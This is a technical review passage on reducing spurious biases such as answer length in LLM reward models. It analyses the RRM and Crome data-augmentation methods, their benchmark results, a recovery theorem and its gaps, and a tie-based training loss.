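Here $P^*$ is 1 if answer A should win, 0 if B should win, and 0.5 for a tie. A pair with one mismatched answer is kept if the ordinary model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.8 or less. A tie is kept if the model's predicted probability that A wins is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

Fourteen new pairs for each of the 700,000 originals make 9.8 million, of which a random half, 4.9 million, were scored. The final training set contains 2.4 million pairs including the originals, so about 1.7 million of the scored pairs, or roughly 35%, passed the filter. The ordinary reward model was therefore noticeably wrong on about a third of the scored pairs, even though they only require recognising which answers belong to the prompt. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these were ties, but the share is probably large, since the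 ordinary model had never trained on a pair labelled as equal.

The filter also affects length. In the original data, chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones, mostly because of SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which together supply more than half the data. Liu and colleagues found that in the filtered data, chosen answers are slightly shorter on average. The filter must cause this reversal, because the mismatched pairs added by shuffling are exactly balanced in length, and chosen answers are still longer on average in the original pairs. An ordinary model with a length bias makes most of its mistakes when a short matching answer is paired with a long mismatched one, so the filter mostly keeps pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

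RRM therefore combines a shuffle, which balances all properties of individual answers, with a filter, which then overrepresents pairs that contradict the biases of one reward model. Only the shuffle follows from the causal argument. Liu and colleagues report no run without the filter, so their experiments cannot show how much each step contributes.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it, an openly available language model from Google with about 9 billion parameters, as a pairwise ranking model, once on the original data and once on the augmented data. They did the same with the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

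| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9B | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| RRM, 9B | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| Ordinary, 2B | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| RRM, 2B | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

Most of the improvement at 9B comes from Chat-Hard, where a causal correction should help. RRM ranked 299 of the 456 pairs correctly, up from 235. The Safety score rose by 5.4 points, despite the concern about unsafe answers in the new pairs.

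RRM did worse on Reasoning, the benchmark's largest category, where its error rate was 9.4%, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary model. The plain average of the four categories gives Chat-Hard the same weight as Reasoning, although Reasoning has three times as many pairs. Weighting each category by its number of pairs reduces RRM's overall gain from 3.5 points to about 1.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, and that developers could use other rewards there, such as checking against a known answer. If artifacts matter less, that would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. In an appendix, they offer a better explanation for the smaller model's decline: some of the quality of reasoning is context-free. In the palindrome example, L2 fails on capital letters, and a programmer can spot the fault without knowing the prompt. When W2 and L2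 appear under the wine prompt, the tie label trains the model to ignore the difference between working and faulty code.

Dilution may also contribute, since original pairs make up only about 29% of RRM's training data and are the only ones that compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Half of the eight mismatched pairs also label a rejected answer as the better one, and in mathematics a rejected answer is often wrong. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

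The 2B model improved by 1.24 points on average, about a third of the gain at 9B. Its Safety score did not change, and its Reasoning score fell by 2.2 points.

### Best-of-N selection and answer length

Liu and colleagues also ran best-of-N tests on AlpacaEval, with Gemma-2-9b-it writing 8 or 64 answers to each instruction.

| Reward model | N | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
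|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9B | 8 | 50.14 | 36.87 | 3,072 |
| RRM, 9B | 8 | 53.19 | 47.68 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, 9B | 64 | 57.62 | 40.52 | 2,992 |
| RRM, 9B | 64 | 63.03 | 62.82 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, 2B | 8 | 45.83 | 44.21 | 2,264 |
| RRM, 2B | 8 | 47.19 | 54.37 | 1,749 |
| Ordinary, 2B | 64 | 52.23 | 47.32 | 2,316 |
| RRM, 2B | 64 | 56.50 | 60.42 | 1,870 |

With 64 candidates, the 9B version of RRM chose answers 41% shorter than those chosen by the ordinary model. RRM's answers won more often even on the uncorrected win rate, which favors long answers. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points for RRM but by less than 4 for the ordinary model, which suggests that much of the ordinary model's selection among the extra candidates was based on something other than quality.

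A larger reward model did not remove the length bias. At both values of N, the ordinary 9B model selected longer answers than the ordinary 2B model and had a lower length-controlled win rate, although its accuracy on RewardBench was almost 10 points higher. RRM kept its advantage at both model sizes.

### Training a policy, with and without ties

Liu and colleagues then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so it trains the policy directly on preference pairs. They used the reward model only to choose those pairs. Gemma-2-9b-it generated five answers to each prompt, the reward model compared all ten possible pairs, and the best and worst answers became the training pair.

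The RRM paper compared four reward models, including RRM without the tied pairs and ODIN, an earlier method with separate outputs for quality and length. The evaluation used AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10.

| Reward model used for DPO | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | MT-Bench, overall | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
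|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.02 | 6.33 | 7.27 | 41.07 | 33.46 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.66 | 8.13 | 8.39 | 37.13 | 48.29 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.70 | 7.87 | 8.31 | 43.31 | 52.49 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.65 | 8.21 | 8.44 | 43.24 | 51.73 | 1,722 |

All three debiased reward models produced much better policies than the ordinary one, and the differences among those three policies were much smaller. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues claimed that RRM performed best on both benchmarks. In the revised version, they limited the claim to AlpacaEval and the first turn of MT-Bench, since ODIN and RRM without ties both have higher overall MT-Bench scores.

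Removing the ties changed the length-controlled win rate by 0.76 points. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so this difference could easily be chance. On MT-Bench the version without ties scored 0.13 higher overall and 0.34 higher on the second turn. Answer length was the same to within one character.

The comparison shows no sign that ties matter much, though it covers only DPO, not RewardBench or best-of-N. This is awkward for the causal argument, which depends on the ties. A pair with one mismatched answer trains the model to prefer a relevant answer to an irrelevant one. The model can do this by giving relevance a large enough weight, whatever weight it gives to length. Only the ties directly train it to ignore length.

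### Planted phrases and emoji

Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact in the training data, so they knew exactly which preference was spurious. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers, then trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on the altered data. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, and the researchers added the prefix to each answer with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They counted how often the selected answer had the prefix.

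A reward model that ignores the prefix would select prefixed answers at the injection rate, while one that always prefers the prefix would select a prefixed answer whenever at least one candidate has it. At an injection rate of 5%, at least one candidate has the prefix for 34% of instructions with 8 candidates and 96% with 64, so best-of-64 selection can make a rare artifact appear in nearly every selected answer. RRM selected prefixed answers less often than the ordinary model with both 8 and 64 candidates.

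A second experiment mixed two artifacts. The researchers put 10% of the chosen answers entirely in bold, then appended an emoji to a random 10%. At selection time they added only the emoji, and RRM again chose answers with the artifact less often.

The prefix and the emoji are ideal cases for RRM because they depend only on the answer and have nothing to do with quality. Adding a prefix to a finished answer also leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so the comparison isolates the artifact, whereas in the length results a shorter answer may differ from a longer one in many other ways.

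### Does the augmentation remove the artifact's effect?

Proposition 3.2 states that if a reward model trains on the original pairs and the 14 new ones, the causal graph has no arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label $C$. The proof is by contradiction: if the arrow existed, R1 and R2 would fail, which according to Liu and colleagues would contradict the labels of the new pairs. R1 can't support this conclusion, since it holds automatically when $A$ is a fixed function of the two answers. The argument therefore depends on R2, which requires $A$ to be irrelevant at every value of $S$.

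Of the 15 pairs, only the original compares two answers that both address the prompt, and it has the same length bias as before. Each new pair includes at least one off-topic answer, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in those pairs and still reward it when both answers are on topic.

The following counterexample is not in the paper. Let the reward be

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \text{ does not address } x \\ 4 + b\,\ell(y) & \text{if } y \text{ addresses } x \end{cases}$$

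where $\ell(y)$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $b$ is a length bonus. Setting $b = 2$ gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows an additive model, $r(x,y) = 4\,m(x,y) + 2\,\ell(y)$, where $m$ is 1 if the answer addresses the prompt and 0 otherwise. In this model the length bonus applies everywhere.

| Comparison | Label in RRM's data | On-topic bonus only | Additive model |
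|---|---|---|---|
| Short on-topic answer beats long off-topic answer | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Long on-topic answer beats short off-topic answer | 1 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Long off-topic answer beats short off-topic answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Long on-topic answer beats short on-topic answer of equal quality | None | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The model with the on-topic bonus ranks every mismatched pair correctly and assigns probability 0.5 to every tie, yet it prefers the longer of two equally good on-topic answers with probability 0.88. The new pairs push $b$ very slightly up rather than towards zero, because a larger bonus makes long on-topic answers beat off-topic ones by a wider margin. The original pairs therefore determine the bonus. If the longer answer wins in 60% of them and the model has no other information for predicting the winner, the best value for $b$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx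 0.41$, the same as without augmentation. Selection and reinforcement learning then compare mostly on-topic answers, where the bonus applies.

The construction works for any artifact. A reward model could give a bonus for bullet points, confident phrasing or a stock opening, but only when the answer is relevant. If an ordinary reward model already did this, its predictions for all the new pairs would be within 0.2 of the labels, so the filter would discard them all and leave RRM's training set unchanged.

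An additive model cannot do this. Suppose that $S = 0$ whenever neither answer addresses the prompt. In the judge's formula from the proof of Proposition 3.1, without the error term, the tie labels then require $\sigma(\beta_a A + \alpha) = 0.5$ for every value of $A$, which is possible only if $\beta_a = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$. Proposition 3.2 is therefore correct for additive models if training fits the ties exactly.

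Counting the on-topic bonus as part of $S$ also reconciles the counterexample with the proposition, but then the proposition no longer guarantees that the reward ignores length. If $S$ means only how well an answer meets the need of the prompt, the counterexample violates RRM's assumption that $S$ and $A$ together determine the label. Two pairs can both have $S = 0$ and the same difference in length but different label probabilities, 0.88 on topic and 0.50 off topic. The guarantee therefore assumes that the artifact acts in the same way whether or not the answers are relevant.

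### Why RRM worked anyway

RRM's results show that the trained model did not fully exploit this escape. In best-of-N selection, all candidates answer the same prompt, so a reward model that kept its full length bonus for on-topic answers would have kept choosing long ones. Instead, the average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters at N = 64, and the DPO policy's answers also became shorter. In the prefix and emoji tests, the artifacts also appeared in on-topic answers, and RRM selected answers containing them less often.

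One possible explanation is that a neural network uses much the same features to judge relevant and irrelevant answers. Learning to ignore length in irrelevant answers would then reduce length's effect in relevant ones too, roughly as in the additive model. The filter's results support this for the ordinary reward model, which was wrong on about a third of the new pairs, so its preferences were not confined to relevant answers. The lower Reasoning score also fits this explanation, because a network with shared features would lose some sensitivity to context-free errors along with its sensitivity to length.

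The filter could also explain the shorter answers. It biased the new pairs towards short winners, so they would push a general weight on length below zero, while the original pairs would push it above zero. The two biases could roughly cancel, making answers shorter without making the model invariant to length. That balance would depend on the mixture of data and might not hold for prompts where the length bias is unusually strong or reversed.

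Under either explanation, some of the bias could remain. Liu and colleagues do not report how long the answers were before selection, so 1,770 characters may or may not reflect a preference for length. The smaller RRM chose answers averaging 1,749 characters when choosing from 8 candidates and 1,870 when choosing from 64, which could indicate a slight remaining preference for length. The most direct check would be to lengthen an on-topic answer without improving it and see whether its reward changes, as Fein and colleagues did with GSM8K solutions. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test for the prefix and the emoji but not for length.

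### The methods that followed

Liu and colleagues posted RRM in September 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. An earlier method, Contrast Instructions (2023), also changed the training data to make reward models more consistent. It replaced a prompt or answer with a similar one and trained the reward model to distinguish the two. RRM's contribution was to derive the new pairs and their labels from a causal graph. Later papers on causal data augmentation compare their methods with RRM.

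*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes pairing prompts with random answers as effective, but its own method adds adversarial examples to the training set. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes causal approaches of this kind as staying "within the bounds of the existing preference dataset". Its method finds cases where the reward model fails and generates new examples from them. This requires no change to the model's architecture and can be combined with other methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead works inside the reward model.

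The closest successor is Crome. Srivastava and colleagues call RRM-style augmentation coarse, but they keep its ties under irrelevant prompts. They say these ties teach the model to disregard spurious differences "when causal relevance is absent", the same condition the on-topic bonus relies on. To cover the remaining case, in which both answers are relevant but differ in quality, they have a language model rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute.

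## Rewriting an answer to raise or lower one quality

RRM's new pairs never compare two answers that both address the prompt. Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, adds such pairs by rewriting an existing answer to be better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and trains the reward model on the original and the rewrite. It builds on earlier work in which researchers trained text classifiers on pairs of texts that differ as little as possible.

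### From one preference pair to ten rewrites

The starting data is UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and the oracle LLM in the main experiments is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair goes through four steps, and each step has its own prompt:

1. The oracle reads the user's prompt and both answers and names five "mutually exclusive" attributes for rating an answer, with importance weights that sum to 1. The instructions add that the attributes should depend largely on the question.
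2. For each attribute, the oracle lists five "causal elements", concrete features of an answer that raise or lower that attribute.
3. The oracle upgrades the rejected answer and degrades the chosen one, one attribute at a time. The instructions ask for a significant change in the named attribute and strict preservation of everything else.
4. A verification prompt asks whether the attribute changed noticeably and everything else stayed the same. Only rewrites that pass become training pairs.

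Five attributes, each with one upgrade and one degradation, give ten rewrites for every original pair. The reward model compares each rewrite only with the answer it came from:

$$\tilde{A}_{(C_j \leftarrow \text{upgraded})} \succ A_{\text{rejected}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{chosen}} \succ \tilde{A}_{(C_j \leftarrow \text{degraded})}$$

Here $C_j$ is the attribute that the oracle changed, and the tilde marks a rewritten answer. This design never compares a rejected answer whose accuracy has been improved with the chosen answer, so nobody has to decide which of the two is now better, which can be hard.

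The causal pairs enter the ordinary preference loss, which does not use the importance weights. A conciseness pair with a weight of 0.1 therefore counts as much as an accuracy pair with a weight of 0.3, and the reward model has to learn from the original pairs how much accuracy should matter relative to conciseness.

After verification, the researchers apply the same confidence filter as RRM. The raw data, including the tied pairs, is 21 times the size of the original set. Verification and filtering remove about seven of every eight new pairs, leaving a final training set about 3.5 times the size of the original.

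Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the rewriting costs about 120 US dollars, compared with 300 for training the reward model. The estimate covers 600,000 responses at 0.40 dollars per million output tokens, which works out to 500 tokens each. It is probably low because the rewriting prompt also asks for a written analysis before each new answer, and naming attributes, listing elements and verifying would add 16 calls per pair if each ran separately.

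### Two causes of global warming

The paper follows one pair of answers through the whole process. Both respond to a request for a table of two causes of global warming. The chosen answer opens with "Sure, here is a table", explains how greenhouse gases and land use changes warm the planet, and closes by noting that there are other causes. The rejected answer has the same two rows with less explanation and ends with "See Table 1 for additional information", although there is no Table 1.

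The table lists the upgrades and then the degradations, with the oracle's five attributes in order of weight. The word counts, which are not from the paper, are approximate and exclude the symbols used to draw the table.

| Rewrite | Words before | Words after | Main change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upgraded | 64 | 96 | Adds how the gases trap heat and why dark surfaces absorb more of it | Pass |
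| Completeness, upgraded | 64 | 107 | Adds the trapping of heat, an example and a caveat | Pass |
| Clarity, upgraded | 64 | 90 | Adds the trapping of heat and an example, and explains "albedo" | Pass |
| Format, upgraded | 64 | 69 | Adds an opening sentence | Pass |
| Conciseness, upgraded | 64 | 55 | Drops the header row | Fail |
| Accuracy, degraded | 135 | 123 | Claims that the gases "make the sky brighter" | Pass |
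| Completeness, degraded | 135 | 55 | Empties the description column | Pass |
| Clarity, degraded | 135 | 100 | Deletes the trapping of heat and the example | Pass |
| Format, degraded | 135 | 132 | Turns the table into running text | Pass |
| Conciseness, degraded | 135 | 218 | Adds padding and repetition | Pass |

Nine rewrites pass, and in eight of the nine resulting pairs the longer answer is preferred. A model that only counts words would get those eight right. In the ninth pair, the rewrite degrades conciseness by padding the answer, so the shorter answer is preferred. One example cannot show how common this pattern is, but its cause is general, because improving an answer usually means adding something and the easiest way to make one worse is to delete something.

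The attributes also overlap, although the oracle was told to make them mutually exclusive. An explanation of how each cause warms the planet counts towards Accuracy, Completeness and Clarity in the oracle's lists of elements. The rejected answer contains no clear factual error, so the oracle raised its accuracy by adding explanation, which also made it more complete. To lower clarity, the oracle deleted much of the same explanation. The reward model still learns, reasonably, that the explained version is better, but the pairs do not isolate the three qualities.

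Some rewrites also change things unrelated to the target attribute. All five upgrades delete the pointer to the missing Table 1, which the oracle lists as a fault of clarity and format, so the pair meant to teach accuracy also trains the model to penalize that pointer. The rewrite that lowers conciseness introduces a contradiction. The original says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but the padding says that sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". The verifier passed this rewrite. The original claim is itself doubtful, since forests are usually darker than the fields that replace them, and no step checks the original answers for errors.

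The rewrite meant to improve conciseness lost its header row, and the verifier rejected it. The main text still presents a paraphrase of that rewrite as an example of Crome's augmentation.

### The oracle decides what counts as a cause

Format and conciseness count as causal for this prompt only because the oracle listed them, and the detailed elements also depend on its judgement. Under Format, the oracle lists a concise introductory sentence as a merit, and the upgraded answer gains the opening "Here are two potential causes for global warming in a table:". Under Conciseness, it lists unnecessary introductory phrases as a fault. Liu and colleagues treat stock openings as a typical artifact, and Srivastava and colleagues say a biased reward model might favour the polite phrase "Sure, I can help you with that." In this example, the winner of Crome's pair differs from the loser mainly by an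 opening sentence and the missing pointer.

Such features may get onto the list because the second prompt, which asks for the causal elements, includes which answer the judge accepted and which the judge rejected. Several of the resulting elements describe this particular pair. For example, only the chosen answer closes by remarking that global warming has many causes, and the oracle lists such a remark as a merit under both Completeness and Clarity. The prompt includes a warning against relying on the two examples, but an oracle given the judge's choice can still justify any feature of the winning answer. If the judge preferred an answer for its friendly opening, the oracle could turn that preference into a causal element, and Crome would then train the reward model on the bias it is meant to remove.

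One piece of evidence that the oracle's lists are sensible is an experiment in which Srivastava and colleagues replaced them with five fixed attributes that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Rewriting answers along these attributes gave clearly worse accuracy on RewardBench. But the fixed attributes are both less related to quality and the same for every prompt, so either difference could explain the drop. Length and formatting were poor choices to apply to every prompt, yet the oracle chose similar attributes for the global-warming table.

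The other test compares two oracles. For 50 random UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers collected the attribute lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT, an openly available Google model, and asked two newer language models to count the attributes that appeared in both. GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.72 shared attributes out of 5, and Gemini 3 Pro counted 3.52.

The count overstates the overlap, because two attributes on one list can match the same attribute on the other. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the judge reported an overlap of 5 out of 5, but Gemma's five attributes matched only three of Gemini's. Agreement between two Google models is also weak evidence that they are right. For a question about what one can infer from a short description, both listed confidence as a causal attribute. Confidence matters there because the correct answer is that nobody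 can tell, but in other settings it is a well-known reason judges favor wrong answers.

### The recovery theorem

The June 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues supports the method with a theorem. It states that training on ideal rewrites recovers the true reward even when there are a great many spurious features. The setting is much simpler than real text. An answer has $k$ causal attributes $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and $\ell$ spurious ones $S_1, \dots, S_\ell$, and each takes only the value $+1$ or $-1$. The true reward depends on the causal attributes alone, one at a time and in pairs:

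$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \ne i'} \theta_{i,i'} C_i C_{i'}$$

Most of the coefficients $\theta$ are zero, so the reward is sparse. The learned reward can also depend on the spurious attributes and on every product of two attributes. With 5 causal and 100 spurious attributes, 15 features are purely causal and 5,550 involve a spurious attribute.

Each training example takes an answer and flips one randomly chosen causal attribute, leaving the other causal attributes as they were. A regression then tries to explain the change in true reward from the changes in the features:

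$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_b \|b\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{F}b = \Delta R^*$$

The rows of $\mathbf{F}$ are the examples, its columns are the changes in each feature, and $\|b\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Many sets of coefficients may fit the data perfectly. This method, a relative of the lasso, picks the set with the smallest $\|b\|_1$, which tends to make most coefficients zero.

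Suppose $C_1$ is accuracy, with a coefficient of 2, and $S$ is length, with $+1$ for a long answer and $-1$ for a short one. Correcting an inaccurate answer moves $C_1$ from $-1$ to $+1$ and raises the reward by 4. The product $C_1 S$ rises by 2 if the answer is long and falls by 2 if it is short. If the reward rises by 4 in both cases, $C_1 S$ cannot explain any of the increase. Length never changes, so its column in $\mathbf{F}$ contains only zeros, as does the column for every product of two spurious attributes. In the larger example, this removes 5,050 of the 5,550 unwanted features.

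The theorem bounds the remaining error, with high probability, by

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of rewritten examples, $c$ is a constant, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true coefficients apart from the few largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 increases the square-root term by about 41%, and doubling the number of examples makes up for it. If only the few largest coefficients are nonzero, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ is zero and the recovery is exact.

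### Why the theorem says little about the trained model

The theorem removes the effect of length in a way that does not carry over to Crome. If a reward fits the ideal rewrites, adding a bonus $b$ for long answers gives a reward that fits equally well, because the two answers in each pair have the same length and the bonus cancels. The rewrites therefore provide no evidence about $b$, and the regression sets it to zero only because it penalizes large coefficients.

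Crome trains its reward model with the ordinary preference loss on data that includes the original pairs, in which longer answers win more often. Those pairs can set $b$ above zero, just as they can under RRM. Ideal rewrites would still help indirectly, because the better a model detects accuracy, the less length adds to its predictions on the original pairs. But this is weaker than recovering the true reward, and it would fail wherever the model still measures quality poorly.

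The regression also uses the exact size of each change in reward, whereas a preference pair records only which answer is better. In the example above, we could determine the coefficient because we knew that a correction raised the reward by 4, not by 1.

The guarantee's constants are also a problem. The proof allows fewer than $k/80$ coefficients to count as the "few largest". Crome uses five attributes per prompt, so none can count, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains every coefficient. With the proof's constant $c = 4\sqrt{2}$, the bound is then at least 4.5 times $\|\theta\|_1$, whereas setting every coefficient to zero without using any data would give an error of at most $\|\theta\|_1$. Recovering even one coefficient exactly would require more than 80 causal attributes.

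Constants in such proofs are often loose, and a sharper argument might give a useful bound. But the proof also has a gap, because it treats the average squared value of each column of $\mathbf{F}$ as close to 1. A causal attribute flips in only one example out of $k$, changing by 2, so the average square is $4/k$, which is 0.8 for five attributes but 0.04 for a hundred. The step therefore fails where the bound would start to be informative. Rescaling the columns fixes the average but also cancels the factor of $1/k$ that the proof needs in the correlations between columns. This gap does not undermine the intuition about long and short answers, but the proof as printed does not establish the stated rate.

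The assumption that matters most in practice is that spurious attributes never depend on causal ones, so changing an answer's accuracy must leave its length, tone and formatting exactly as they were. But a diagram of the rewriting process in the same preprint's appendix includes a group of spurious attributes that change along with the causal one. Its caption states that some spurious features "can get dragged along" and that separating them "is very hard".

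If clearer answers are always longer, the columns for clarity and length are identical, and a regression cannot determine which one the reward depends on. The global-warming rewrites are close to this, with the longer answer winning eight times out of nine.

### What changed in the conference version

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper omits the theorem and its proof without giving a reason. The training section still contains a remark about the size of the error that refers to the omitted result. The limitations section lists formal guarantees of spurious invariance as future work.

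The newer version also makes more modest causal claims. The preprint's abstract describes Crome as "grounded in" an explicit causal model, while the ICLR abstract by Srivastava and colleagues uses "inspired by". In the body of the newer version, they describe the causal graph as conceptual and acknowledge that the implementation relies on stand-in attributes from the oracle. The preprint presented the attributes as causal, but the new abstract adds that they may only be what "the oracle deems to be" causally relevant, which is a fairer description of the global-warming example.

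The preprint reports about ten rewritten pairs and one tied pair for each original pair before filtering, while the ICLR version reports about ten of each kind. In both versions, the final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original data. The ICLR version also adds policy training with DPO, a comparison at matched data budgets, the two tests of the oracle's attribute lists, and checks on whether the rewrites introduce new biases.

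### How much the rewrites change by accident

The researchers checked the rewrites for length, sycophancy and refusals. For length, they plotted the difference in length between the winning and losing answers. The differences cluster more tightly around zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original pairs, so winners are less often much longer than losers. They conclude that the rewrites do not reinforce a bias towards long answers.

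Their plot supports a narrower conclusion. They describe the distribution as closely mirroring that of the original data, and Liu and colleagues found that chosen answers in UltraFeedback, among other sources, were longer on average. A model can exploit even small differences in length if the longer answer wins more often than not, and the paper does not report how often it wins in the rewritten pairs.

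GPT-4.1 mini scored answers from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement with the user. The upgraded answers scored low, like the rejected answers they came from. This check is useful because an oracle asked to improve instruction-following might produce answers that agree more with the user. However, it would miss upgraded answers that side with a mistaken user if the judge did not notice the mistake.

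The researchers conclude from refusal rates that the rewrites can calibrate a model's behaviour on unsafe requests, but this evidence is weak. Among prompts that GPT-4.1 classed as safety-critical, 17.2% of the original chosen answers and 21.3% of the upgraded rejected answers were refusals. The standard deviations are 9.5 and 13.3 points, far larger than the 4.1-point difference.

The paper's rewriting instructions also differ from its definition of a counterfactual. Under the definition, changing an attribute changes everything that depends on it, so a clearer answer that needs more words is a valid counterfactual. The instructions tell the oracle to preserve everything else, which would mean making the answer clearer at the same length. This second kind of rewrite is more useful for training, because the reward model cannot attribute an improvement in clarity to length when length stays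 fixed. It is also harder to write, and sometimes impossible.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, a method that Reber and colleagues published in 2024, deals with the same weakness in a different task, estimating how strongly a reward model responds to one attribute of an answer. Comparing the rewards before and after a language model changes that attribute can mix its effect with the effects of accidental changes. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Reber and colleagues found that such edits often alter "off-target attributes" too, for example by making the text more formal or removing HTML tags.

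RATE addresses this by using rewrites of rewrites. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a reward model gives 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for formality, and that the rewriter makes every casual text formal, whatever its instructions.

| Version | Accurate | Formal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, with accuracy removed | No | Yes | 1.3 |
| Second rewrite, with accuracy restored | Yes | Yes | 2.3 |

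Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.7 for accuracy, which is too small because the first rewrite also became more formal. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives the correct 1.0, because the rewriter made both formal.

The cancellation works only if the second pass adds no new side effects. If each pass made the text more formal and added another 0.3, the second rewrite would score 2.6 and the estimated effect would be 1.3, which is too large. A second rewrite also cannot correct a change that always comes with the attribute. If removing accuracy always shortens the answer and restoring it always lengthens it, the comparison still includes the difference in length.

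Crome's training pairs use the simpler comparison, an original against a rewrite. The design partly guards against the rewriter's habits because the rewrite wins every upgrade pair and loses every degradation pair. If the rewriter makes all its output more formal, the more formal answer wins five times and loses five times, so formality does not predict the winner. This balance holds only if verification and filtering remove equal numbers of upgrades and degradations. In the global-warming example, four upgrades and five degradations survive verification, and the researchers do not report totals for the whole dataset.

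The balance does not correct for changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Upgrades tend to add words and degradations tend to remove them, so the longer answer is usually the preferred one in both cases. A developer could borrow RATE's idea and train on the first and second rewrites. This would remove the rewriter's general habits from the pairs but require another call per pair, and the length difference would remain. Crome instead reuses the rewritten pairs under unrelated prompts and labels them as ties.

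## Training with ties

Crome's upgrade and degrade rewrites train a reward model to detect differences in quality but not to ignore irrelevant differences, and many of them change length or tone along with the target attribute. A developer can train the model to ignore a difference by giving it two answers that differ in that way and labeling them a tie.

### A loss that is lowest at equal scores

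Let $d$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. In a pairwise ranking model, which has no separate scores, $d$ is the log-odds that the first answer wins. The tie loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

The tie loss is the average of two ordinary preference losses, one with the first answer as the winner and one with the second. At $d = 0$ both losses are 0.693, so their average is too. If the first answer leads by 2, the two losses are 0.13 and 2.13, and the tie loss is 1.127. The tie loss is the same if the second answer leads by 2. It never falls below 0.693, because with a target of 0.5 the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.5.

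The slope of the tie loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.5$, which is 0.38 at $d = 2$ and never exceeds 0.5. The slope of the preference loss approaches 1 for a badly misranked pair, so a tie label corrects the model more gently than a preference label does.

Suppose a model uses only length and the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, which gives longer answers a lead of 0.41. Adding one tie between a long and a short answer for each original pair lowers the average target to 0.55 and the lead to 0.20. Nine ties per pair lower the lead to 0.04. Ties therefore shrink the bias but don't fully remove it as long as the original pairs stay in the training set. This reduction requires the model to give length the same weight in the ties as in the original pairs.

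Srivastava and colleagues add the tie loss to the ordinary preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original and rewritten pairs}} \log \sigma(d_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(d_{12}), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Here $d_{wl}$ is the winner's lead over the loser and $d_{12}$ is the score difference in a tied pair. The plus sign corrects the published formula, which has a minus before the second sum in the June 2025 preprint and in both the main text and appendix of the ICLR version. With a minus, training would push tied scores apart, and the total would have no minimum because the tie loss grows without limit as $d_{12}$ grows. Both versions describe the term as encouraging a difference near zero, so the minus is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who implements Crome from the printed formula needs to change it.

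Crome also applies RRM's confidence filter to ties. The filter keeps only the ties where an ordinary reward model scores one answer higher than the other by about 0.85 or more, which means a tie loss of at least 0.78. Crome therefore trains on the ties that the ordinary model gets clearly wrong.

### Three ways to make a tie

As in RRM's mismatched ties, the main method in Crome keeps two existing answers unchanged and replaces their prompt with an unrelated one. In one example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and the new prompt is about the differences between the serial communication standards RS232 and RS485.

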